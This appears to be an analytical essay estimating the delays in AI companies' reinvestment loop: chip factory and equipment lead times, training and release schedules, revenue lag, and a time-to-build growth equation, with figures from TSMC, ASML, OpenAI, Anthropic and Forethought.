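The article also gives another value for *a*. In its discussion of uncertainties, Epoch AI writes that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year. It doesn't explain the difference, which matters quite a lot:

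| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if only the last expansion is late | Delay if every step is slower |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

So the forecast depends at least as much on whether companies wait between expansions as on how long a factory takes to build. Epoch AI describes investors who check the returns before paying for more, which fits the last column. But compute was already more than doubling every year when very large data centers had lead times of two years or more, which was possible only because companies ordered their next expansion before the previous one was finished. If they keep doing so, the delay is probably closer to two years than to five.

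### The forecast after a year and a half

It is too early to test clearly whether every step is slower. If it is, growth should have fallen from 2.2 times a year to about 1.8 times during 2026. A company that had $15 billion of compute in mid-2025 would then have about $40 billion by the end of 2026, compared with $49 billion without the slowdown. Outside estimates of a company's compute are rarely precise enough to tell those two figures apart.

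The limited evidence so far doesn't show much slowing. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from about $22 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $32 billion in the third. At that pace, it would grow by a factor of 2.1 in a year, close to the old trend. But TSMC's figures also include other processors and any price increases, so the number of AI chips may have grown more slowly.

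TSMC's total sales are also growing faster. They rose 36% to $122 billion in 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, and in October the company forecast 44% growth for 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its capital spending is rising by about half, from $40 billion or $41 billion in 2025, according to SemiWiki, to between $60 billion and $64 billion in 2026. TSMC raised its spending plan during the year.

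The supply of chipmaking equipment is growing more slowly. ASML expects to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025. ASML (2026) plans to add 30% to its capacity in 2027 and is studying another 30% for 2028, which would raise capacity to about 85 machines a year and then 110. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this expansion would not meet demand. Chip makers have told ASML that they expect their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

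AI chip sales can grow faster than the stock of chipmaking equipment for a while, because manufacturers can upgrade machines, charge more, and give AI a larger share of their output. Smartphones fell from 26% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 21% in the third, while high-performance computing rose from 61% to 68%. That shift can't go on for long, because even if high-performance computing took all of TSMC's business, revenue from it would rise only 47% unless TSMC's total revenue also grew. After that, growth has to come from new capacity, better productivity or higher prices. A slowdown of the kind Epoch AI predicts could still come in the next few years, even though it isn't visible in the 2026 sales figures.

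### Ordering before the returns are in

The forecast of a five-year delay is weakest if investors are willing to order chips before they see the returns. A company that knows its chips will take four years can order them four years ahead and lose no time, but it must guess demand further in advance.

Companies appear to be doing this. SemiWiki quotes TSMC as saying its customers now start working with it at least two to three years ahead. Many of ASML's new orders are for 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 or even 2030. On the April call that Futu transcribed, ASML said chip makers are also backing their expansions through long-term agreements with their own customers.

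Customers who express interest in ordering machines from ASML may not buy them, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. They can change their forecasts before ASML delivers the machines, and ASML has to commit its own money well before then. After a weak year for AI revenue, many of these early plans could give way to the cautious rounds of investment that Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI acknowledges that investors may not need to wait for revenue if they can predict it better, for example from tests of how much useful work a model can do.

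Ordering ahead also doesn't help much if the order is too small. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives an example in which the big cloud companies plan for 30% growth a year over five years and then find they want 40%. They would be about 20 gigawatts short in 2030, and would have had to notice by 2028 to build the missing data centers in time. A chip shortage would be harder to fix, since a new chip factory takes longer to build than a data center.

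### Permits before funding

Epoch AI's figure of four to five years for a new factory includes time for permits and other preparation. Epoch AI puts construction alone at around three years for TSMC's Arizona site and an average of about two and a half years for US chip factories built between 2010 and 2020. Federal environmental reviews averaged around four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be a smaller obstacle now.

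A manufacturer can buy land and apply for permits before anyone has agreed to pay for the factory. TSMC has bought a second large piece of land in Arizona for more factories. If this preparation were done in advance and a new factory took three years, the average in Epoch AI's table would fall from about a year to nine months per tenfold increase. With every step still slowed, the trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive in 2034 instead of 2035.

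Early permits would help, but not much. They wouldn't shorten the one to two years that Wei allows for bringing a finished factory up to full output.

### Factories that cost little compared with their chips

The most important objection could be that chip makers may build new factories before AI companies place the orders that would require them. An AI company spending $300 billion would then wait two to three years for its data centers, and the chips would be ready by then.

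Patel and his co-author argue that there is plenty of money to build more chip factories, or fabs. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, and they estimate that Nvidia uses around 20% of its capacity. Nvidia's share of the investment is then $30 billion, or $6 billion a year on the conservative assumption that the fabs last only five years. On their figures, Nvidia was on course to turn that $6 billion into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. They call this gap a "fab capex overhang" (capex is capital spending). Nvidia's earnings for that year, about $100 billion, would have covered everything TSMC invested over the previous three.

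The comparison makes factories look somewhat cheaper than they are. The $6 billion leaves out TSMC's wages and materials, the memory in each accelerator, and Nvidia's design work. The factory's owner also has to pay the full cost years before it sells the first chip. But even the full $30 billion is only 15% of one year of Nvidia's revenue, so the chip industry's customers could afford to pay for far more capacity.

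Suppliers have their own reasons to be cautious about expanding. Patel and his co-author describe how makers of gas turbines expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that never came, and nearly went bankrupt. Many of the factories that supply data centers pay for themselves only over decades, so their owners need to believe that AI demand will last 10 to 30 years. Buyers could reduce that need by paying enough in the first few years to cover the risk. On this view, the shortage depends partly on price, and supply could grow more than today's plans suggest.

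TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction around the world, according to 张, who also reports that analysts expect its capital spending to reach between $75 billion and $90 billion in 2027. In July it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. But the company has kept some flexibility to scale back. Wei said that the Arizona schedule depends on the market, and TSMC has declined to give a spending figure for the next three years.

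Even with more money, chipmakers may also be unable to buy enough machines. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, but an analyst quoted in Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (2026) estimated that TSMC would get 38 of the 88 EUV machines ASML makes in 2027 but need about 45. ASML can handle its planned increases through 2028 in its existing buildings, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). An expansion well beyond that might require new buildings at ASML and more parts from its suppliers, who would then face the same decision about how far ahead to build.

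## How long training, testing and release take

The example firm's compute is running in month 24, and the firm then allows six months to train a model on it and release it. Developers announce when they release a model but rarely when they started work on it, so estimating how long this step takes requires combining evidence from several companies.

GPT-6 Astra gives a rough upper limit on how long training, testing and release take. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at a Stargate data center in Texas, almost certainly Abilene, according to a Chinese news article (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). In September 2025, Abilene had 105 megawatts of computing equipment, enough to run at most about 75,000 such chips. So OpenAI probably went from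 having a cluster of more than 100,000 chips to releasing the model in less than a year, unless it started training on fewer chips and added the rest during the run.

### From a working cluster to a release

A new cluster needs debugging because one faulty machine can slow or stop a job running on the whole cluster. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Meta's training of its Muse Wonder models in Ohio. Goodput, the share of a run that goes into useful work, was more than 85% in pre-training and more than 90% in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from rewards for good results. An interruption came about once every 47,000 chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, that would mean one every 28 minutes, and the run would have to recover from each in about four minutes to keep its goodput at 85%.

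Ninety days of useful training take 106 days at 85% goodput but would take 180 at 50%, so spending a few weeks on debugging before a long run can save more time than it takes. Developers don't usually publish how long they spend on this debugging. Some of it also happens during the testing at the end of construction, which the example firm has already counted. Opening a site in phases can also let training start earlier. Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of a site while it was still building the rest.

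Before the main training run, researchers test their ideas in smaller experiments, which together use far more compute than the run itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. From the listing documents of two Chinese developers, covering parts of 2024 and 2025, they estimate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest of the spending went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

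These experiments can take many months, but researchers can do most of them on older chips while the new cluster is under construction. The experiments delay the release only if they require the new cluster, for example to test whether a method still works at a larger scale.

Pre-training has often taken about three months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A more recent example is Marin, a project that trains its models in public. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the start of the project's largest run on September 2 and gave December 1, 90 days later, as the expected end of pre-training.

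Developers can partly choose how long a training run takes. GPT-4 took roughly 57 million chip-hours to train, which 100,000 chips of the same kind could supply in 24 days. Developers have mostly used bigger clusters to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner.

Post-training and safety testing are harder to date because they overlap. Astra was already in testing by early August, according to reporting collected on LifeArchitect's page *GPT 6*, so testing lasted at least a month. OpenAI also intended to submit Astra to the US government before release, under a framework the government was still finalizing. Safety problems can interrupt training too. The news outlet Yicai reported on August 19 that OpenAI was pausing the training of its most advanced models for two weeks because its safety systems couldn't keep up.

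The release itself can be quick. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra*, it gave the model to a limited set of organizations on the first day and promised it to paying subscribers and developers over the following days. Security professionals had to wait some weeks longer for a version with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

The example firm could divide its six months as follows.

| Stage | Evidence | Months added |
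|---|---|---|
| Cluster debugging | Length rarely published, partly included in build time | 0.5 |
| Small-scale experiments | Mostly done earlier on other chips | 0 |
| Pre-training | About 3 months for GPT-4 and Marin | 3 |
| Post-training | Length rarely published | 1.5 |
| Safety testing and release | At least 1 month for Astra | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

Only the pre-training figure has much evidence behind it. The time allowed for post-training is a guess, and a developer that finds a serious problem in testing may need much longer.

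### How long a run is worth continuing

A longer run gives a model more training on the same chips, but it also commits the developer to older methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to work out how long a run should last.

Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and can't change its chips or its methods once the run has started. If the run lasts L years, it has to start L years before that date. The amount of calculation is proportional to L. But if chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r per year, starting L years early makes each unit of spending less effective by a factor of exp(−rL). The result is

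Effective compute ∝ L × exp(−rL)

Its derivative with respect to L is exp(−rL) × (1 − rL), which is zero when L = 1/r. When L is less than 1/r, starting a day earlier gains more from the extra training than it loses from using older chips and methods. When L is greater than 1/r, the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and methods.

In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues put the continuous rate of improvement at 0.28 a year for chips and 0.54 for algorithms. Adding these gives r = 0.82, so the best length for a training run, 1/r, is 1.22 years (just under 15 months). Epoch AI later raised both estimates, to 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for chips. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40, and the best length falls to 8.6 months.

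The table compares the effective compute from runs of different lengths with the most that the developer could get.

| Length of run | r = 0.82 | r = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 67% |
| 6 months | 74% | 94% |
| 9 months | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 months | 98% | 94% |
| 18 months | 98% | 70% |

At the faster rate, a six-month run falls only about 6% short of the maximum, so a developer has little reason to run for the full 8.6 months if it can use the chips for something else.

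The best length for a training run depends on what the developer gains by waiting to start. If its budget is also growing and it can't add chips during the run, it can buy a larger cluster by starting later, and the 2022 figures give a best length of 6.5 months. If it can add chips as it buys them, it doesn't have to wait for the larger budget, and Sevilla and colleagues calculate 10.2 months for that case in an addition from May 2026. The example firm already has its chips when it starts, so waiting would improve only its algorithms. With Epoch AI's later estimate, r is then 1.10 and the best length is about 11 months.

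Training runs for large language models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on Epoch AI's data on 38 models. At that pace they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI found slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year, in a wider set of models going back to 2010.

On the faster trend, the largest runs would take more than seven months by the end of 2026, over twice as long as the GPT-4 and Marin runs. That would lengthen the example firm's six months to about ten. The most useful check would be the length of Astra's training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

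Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to maintain that growth, and larger orders for chips and buildings have longer lead times.

Developers don't seem to choose their run lengths with this formula, though. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentorship program involving Epoch AI, compared the formula with 95 real runs. The formula gave different limits under different assumptions, and the longest run, at six months, exceeded only the shortest of them. But the average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, and developers could generally have got more compute per dollar by training for longer. The study also points out that a developer can keep using its chips after a run, which makes it cheaper to buy them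 late and train briefly.

In a reply, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they still see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing later. But the researcher still expected a limit of about a year to hold. The formula is probably best used to set an upper limit on a plan, not to predict what a company will do.

### Why releases come only months apart

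Very large pre-training runs became rarer for a time, but companies kept releasing new models. According to Transformer, defenders of ever-larger training runs say these runs became rarer because companies ran short of chips and researchers found cheaper ways to improve a model. One Epoch AI researcher estimated that a run of 10²⁷ calculations would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time for all its work.

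One of the cheaper ways to release a better model is to keep improving a base model, meaning one that has already been through pre-training. A developer can put the same base model through several rounds of post-training and release the result after each round. It can also make a model faster or cheaper to run without further training.

The 2026 releases of OpenAI and Meta include both new bases and smaller updates.

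| Release | Date in 2026 | What is known about the base |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | In preparation or new in early April | New pre-training |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Between GPT-5.5 and Astra | Not disclosed in the Astra announcement |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Pre-trained on over 100,000 chips |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | By October 1 | Same model as Astra, served faster |
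| Meta Muse Spark | April | Relation to Muse Wonder not disclosed |
| Meta Muse Wonder | October 12 | Had its own pre-training runs |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new pre-train" on April 2, according to *GPT 6*. Judging by its number, GPT-5.6 Sol may well use the same base. The Ultrafast version of GPT-6 Astra produces text up to eight times faster than the standard version. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, attributes the speed to better use of Nvidia's chips.

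Meta introduced Muse Spark in April, according to a link in WebWire's *Infrastructure Explained*. It released Muse Wonder about six months later (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). Lee and colleagues mention pre-training runs for Muse Wonder, which suggests a new base model, but Meta may have reused earlier work.

The example firm can cut its loop delay from 36 months to 33 if it uses its new compute to update an existing base model, because it skips the three months of pre-training. The improvement may be smaller, however, and the firm can probably update a base model only so many times before it needs a new one. OpenAI is still preparing for larger runs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online after Astra.

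It would be a mistake to read the gap between two releases as the time it takes to make a model, because developers work on several at once. Suppose a company spends 12 months on each model and starts a new one every four months. After the first year it releases a model every four months, with three always in progress:

Time to make a model = gap between releases × number of models in progress

Money put into a new project takes 12 months to produce a release, so a forecaster who used the four-month gap between releases as the delay would overestimate the company's speed by a factor of three. Hiring a fourth team would shorten the gap to three months, but each model would still take 12 months.

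The gap between a developer's leading models can also be much longer than a training run. In March 2025 the research group Forethought estimated that a run usually took about three months and that the gap was one to two years. Developers spent most of that time finding improvements worth training on.

### Retraining in a software intelligence explosion

Training time would matter even more if AI systems took over AI research. They might then find better methods faster and faster on existing chips, which some researchers call a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that each new generation would still need months of training before it could help design the next.

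*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, concludes that retraining would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

Forethought's best guess is that AI software must double in efficiency five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. This estimate excludes the time needed to retrain models. With retraining included, the whole cycle gets twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. Developers can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

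Retraining has a larger effect when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would have doubled after one doubling of software, it would take two doublings once retraining is included. The calculation assumes that research and training happen one after the other. In practice, researchers can keep working while a model trains, which would reduce the slowdown.

Forethought also built a spreadsheet model. It begins when a 100-day training run has produced an AI that can do all AI research, and software is improving about ten times as fast as in 2025. Half of the compute from that run goes into finding better algorithms, and the other half into further training. The AI's productivity rises in line with its total training, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Progress starts slowly because the new training is at first small compared with the original 100 days. In a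 second version, every better algorithm takes effect immediately, without retraining, and all the compute goes into research.

The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the model. Real progress would reach some other limit first, so only the comparison between columns means much.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
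|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. In the simpler calculation, retraining adds only 20%. Forethought explains that the calculation lets runs get shorter as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes they are still long when AI takes over the research. The spreadsheet is therefore closer to what would happen after a sudden breakthrough, while the calculation better fits gradual automation.

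The formula for the best run length supports the gradual version. The spreadsheet starts with algorithms doubling in efficiency every month, which makes r about 8.3 a year and 1/r about 44 days. A developer that saw progress approaching that speed would have a strong reason to cut its runs well below 100 days, if it could spread the training over enough chips.

Part of the threefold slowdown comes from slower research rather than from waiting for a model to train, because only half of the compute goes into research in the version with retraining. On the other hand, in the spreadsheet, each retraining adds to the original training. A developer that had to discard its old model and start again each time could face a longer delay than the table shows.

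Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about three months when it starts, but much more plausible if they already take a month or less. It could also happen if developers found large improvements that need no new pre-training, such as better tools, better prompts or more efficient ways to run a model. The version of the spreadsheet with retraining leaves out such improvements. In a companion paper, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also treat the months of training as a real obstacle but find possible ways around it.

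## How long revenue takes to follow

The last step in the example firm's schedule is the six months between releasing a model and receiving money it can reinvest. This step can include three delays:

- **Adoption:** customers need time to find out what a new model can do, approve it and change how they work.
- **Filling:** usage has to grow until it takes up the new capacity.
- **Payment:** customers use the service, receive a bill and pay it.

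Customers can adopt a model while the firm is still building more capacity to run it. New capacity earns money only once it is running and customers want to use it, so:

Date of payment = the later of (capacity ready, demand ready) + payment delay

Suppose new capacity is ready in month 24. If there was enough demand to fill it by month 20, customers wait four months, and faster construction would have brought in revenue sooner. If enough demand arrives only in month 29, the capacity is underused for five months, and faster construction would not have helped.

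The payment delay is usually the shortest. If a company bills at the end of each month and customers pay 30 days later, the money arrives an average of about 45 days after customers use the service. Some customers pay in advance. CoreWeave, a cloud provider that rents compute to AI companies, received $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expected $9 billion in prepayments, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

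### Amodei's estimate of the adoption delay

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was fairly sure a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for very capable AI, would arrive within a few years, but less sure how soon it would earn money. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one or two years later, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

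Most of his reasons concern how large organizations work. A big company's lawyers and security staff have to approve a new tool. Its leaders have to justify the cost, explain the tool to managers below them, and plan how to give it to perhaps 3,000 developers. The company may also have to change security permissions or rewrite old software. Some of the largest uses would take longer still. For example, a drug that AI discovers has to be manufactured and approved by regulators before patients can use it.

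Patel objected that the main problem is that the models can't do the job, not that companies are slow to adopt them. Companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI system could read a company's files in minutes, and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. If Patel is right, much of the delay should disappear once the models are good enough.

Amodei replied that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is as easy for a developer at a large company to set up as for one at a startup, but startups adopt such products many months earlier. This is decent evidence of a real adoption delay, since both groups can buy the same model. It doesn't fully answer Patel, because large companies may have older, more complicated software that the model handles less well.

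Adoption also continues after a customer signs up. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026. This means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had in the earlier period used for comparison, which is usually a year before.

### Anthropic's revenue

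Anthropic's sales show how quickly revenue can grow when adoption goes well. The first two run-rate figures below come from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, February's from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, May's from Fortune (2026), and July's from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The last two come from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* by Ehsan (2026), who calculated the September figure. The monthly growth rates are rough because most of the run rates are dated only by month.

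| Date | Run-rate revenue | Average growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $4 billion | |
| January 2026 | $9 billion | 14% |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | 56% |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 50% |
| July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 18% |
| September 30, 2026 | About $71 billion | 4% |
| October 31, 2026 | About $81 billion | 14% |

Reported revenue is what the company earned over a whole quarter under standard accounting rules. These figures come from Morningstar and Rijo.

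| Quarter | Reported revenue | Growth per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 85% (average over two quarters) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $6.8 billion in the second. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, call it the first quarter on record in which the company added fewer dollars than in the previous one.

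Judging by the run rates, the slowdown seems to have come during the summer and been sharper than it looks in the quarterly figures. The run rate was already above $65 billion in July and rose only about 9% more by the end of September. Much of the third quarter's 47% growth therefore came from customers who had increased their use before the quarter or early in it. In October the run rate rose 14%, a pace that would come to about 48% over a quarter.

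The two measures are consistent, since four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, which is between the July and September run rates. But Anthropic warns that the run rate can change with holiday usage and can include sales to customers later found to have broken its usage policies. Cape Fear Advisors cite the company's estimate that such customers provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, some of which may not recur.

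When Amodei spoke to Patel, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Instead, the run rate rose about ninefold in the first ten months, faster than the 6.8-fold rise implied by a tenfold yearly pace. He also thought that very capable AI might allow revenue to grow by a factor of three to five a year, or even ten, once it was in the hundreds of billions.

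From $81 billion, revenue would reach $1 trillion in 1.1 years if it grew tenfold each year, 1.6 years if it grew fivefold, and 2.3 years if it grew threefold. If it grew only about 65% a year, it would take five years. Amodei's main estimate of one or two years therefore depends on growth staying very fast at a scale no company has reached. As Ehsan notes, Anthropic warns in its own filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. The sales so far can't be used to test Amodei's estimate directly, because he counts from the arrival of a level of AI that he said did not yet exist in February.

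### Whether customers are waiting for capacity

Fast revenue growth doesn't show whether capacity or demand is holding a company back. If customers keep reaching their usage limits, or the company has to ration access, extra capacity can earn money almost at once. The same is probably true if the company pays high prices to rent chips at short notice. If the company raises the limits and usage barely changes, or it has to cut prices to keep its chips in use, customers were not waiting for more capacity.

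Customers were probably waiting for more capacity in May 2026. Anthropic doubled some of its usage limits as soon as it got SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, and its revenue run rate rose by more than a third by July. Customers were also finding new uses for its models during that time, so the extra capacity may not explain all of the growth.

The evidence for the third quarter is mixed. Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term compute, which, according to its filing, it buys in periods of high demand. It also kept signing deals for SpaceX capacity until October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It would have had little reason to pay extra for more chips if many of the ones it already had were idle.

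But revenue grew more slowly than spending on compute, and prices fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without these price cuts, and with the same usage, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, so the cuts explain only a small part of the fall in growth from 144%.

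Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mostly to weaker demand. Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to competitors' models, some customers were concerned about how one of Anthropic's models retained data, and usage may be seasonally low in the third quarter. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and the October figure fits that. Demand probably limited growth more than capacity did for at least part of the summer, even though Anthropic was still short of cheap long-term capacity.

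Outsiders can rarely see idle capacity. Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay for compute it doesn't use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but its researchers can use the spare chips. A rise in the share of compute used for research may be a sign of weak demand, but a company may also decide to do more research when sales are strong.

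Signed contracts give some evidence about future demand. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, according to Kahn. That was less than its revenue in the second quarter. Many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so having many customers now doesn't guarantee that customers will use new capacity in two years.

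### When a late building postpones revenue

CoreWeave is in a different position, because its customers often sign contracts before the capacity is ready. In November 2025 it lowered its revenue forecast for the year from a range of $5.15 billion to $5.35 billion to one of $5.05 billion to $5.15 billion, because an outside developer was late in delivering a data center. The midpoint fell by $150 million, or about 3%. The affected customer agreed to a later schedule that preserved the full value of the contract, so CoreWeave expected to earn the money later rather than lose it.

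By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had about $132.5 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). That is about nine years of revenue at the quarter's pace of $3.66 billion. Most of this money isn't late, because the contracts run for years, but CoreWeave can increase its revenue a great deal without finding new customers. Delays are expensive because CoreWeave borrows to build, and its net interest expense that quarter was $846 million.

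### Estimating the delay for the example firm

A forecaster can estimate the filling delay from the growth in demand. Suppose the example firm's existing chips are just fully used when its new compute doubles its capacity. If demand grows by a fraction g each quarter, the time to fill the new half is:

Time to fill = ln(2) ÷ ln(1 + g) quarters

Some of the new capacity starts earning at once, and some only at the end of the time it takes to fill. With steady percentage growth, the average wait is about 56% of that time. The table adds 1.5 months for payment, based on the monthly billing example above.

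| Growth in demand per quarter | Months to fill | Average wait for usage | Average wait for money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers already waiting | 0 | 0 | 1.5 months |
| 144%, as at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 1.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 47%, as at Anthropic in the third quarter | 5.4 | 3.0 months | 4.5 months |
| 15% | 14.9 | 8.3 months | 9.8 months |

The calculation uses revenue growth as a stand-in for demand, and this estimate is too low if the company is turning customers away. It also assumes that customers can start using the new capacity without a long approval process.

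The firm's allowance of six months is reasonable if demand grows about as fast as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter. It leaves about six weeks for customers to test and approve a new model, which may be enough for startups but is probably too short for many large companies. If demand grows only 15% a quarter, the average wait for money is nearly ten months even without time for testing and approval, and the loop delay for a new model rises from 36 months to about 40.

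## What the delays do to the speed and smoothness of growth

The example firm's loop delay is 36 months if it trains a new model and 24 to 30 months if it serves an existing one. The firm starts new rounds of reinvestment long before the old ones end, and an equation can combine these overlapping rounds into a single growth rate.

### The growth rate of a delayed loop

Let K be the compute that already earns money for the firm, valued at what it cost. Let a be the undelayed growth rate, which equals the money the firm reinvests each year per dollar of that compute. With a = 1.5, $1 billion of compute provides $1.5 billion a year for buying more. If the loop delay is D years, then

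dK/dt = a × K(t − D)

The left side is the rate at which the firm gains compute today. It depends on the compute the firm had D years ago, because revenue from that smaller stock paid for today's additions.

Now suppose K grows at a steady continuous rate g, so that it multiplies by exp(g) every year. The stock D years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(gD), which gives

g = a × exp(−gD)

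Ordinary algebra can't solve this for g, because g appears on both sides. The Lambert W function can. W(x) is the number w for which w × exp(w) = x. For example, W(4.5) is about 1.27, because 1.27 × exp(1.27) is about 4.5. Multiplying both sides of the growth equation by D × exp(gD) gives gD × exp(gD) = aD, so gD must be W(aD), and

g = W(aD) ÷ D

Many mathematical programs include W. In a spreadsheet, it is just as easy to try different values of g until the two sides of the growth equation match. With a = 1.5, the results are:

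| Loop delay | Continuous rate g | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| 1 year | 0.73 | 2.07-fold | 11.5 months |
| 2 years | 0.52 | 1.69-fold | 16 months |
| 3 years | 0.42 | 1.53-fold | 20 months |

In the one-year row, the firm has 2.07 times as much compute as it had a year ago. Revenue from last year's compute therefore pays for additions at a yearly rate of 1.5 ÷ 2.07 = 0.73 of today's stock. Continuous growth at that rate multiplies the stock by 2.07 in a year, which confirms the figure. The first year of delay reduces growth far more than the next two combined.

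Economists call this problem time to build. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025), a survey, traces the idea to William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and credits Michał Kalecki (1935) with first connecting build delays to economy-wide ups and downs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1982) later showed how random changes in technology can grow into business cycles in an economy with build delays. The survey also cites a study by Petya Koeva (2000) that found companies took about two years on average to install a new facility, in line with the example firm's 24 months.

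Kalecki's version, in which an investment becomes fully productive after a fixed wait, leads to the same growth equation. In the survey, the solution is an upper limit on an economy's growth, because people consume part of what it produces. An AI company must also pay wages and other costs, so *a* should count only the money left for compute.

### Worn-out chips and the example firm

Chips fail, and old ones eventually earn less than they cost to run. If the firm loses compute at a continuous rate δ, the equation becomes

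dK/dt = a × K(t − D) − δ × K(t)

and the growth rate is

g = W(aD × exp(δD)) ÷ D − δ

The table below applies this to the example firm, with a = 1.5 and an illustrative loss of 0.2 a year, which corresponds to an average chip life of five years.

| Use of the new compute | Loop delay | Growth per year, no losses | Growth per year, with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 36 months | 1.53-fold | 1.41-fold |
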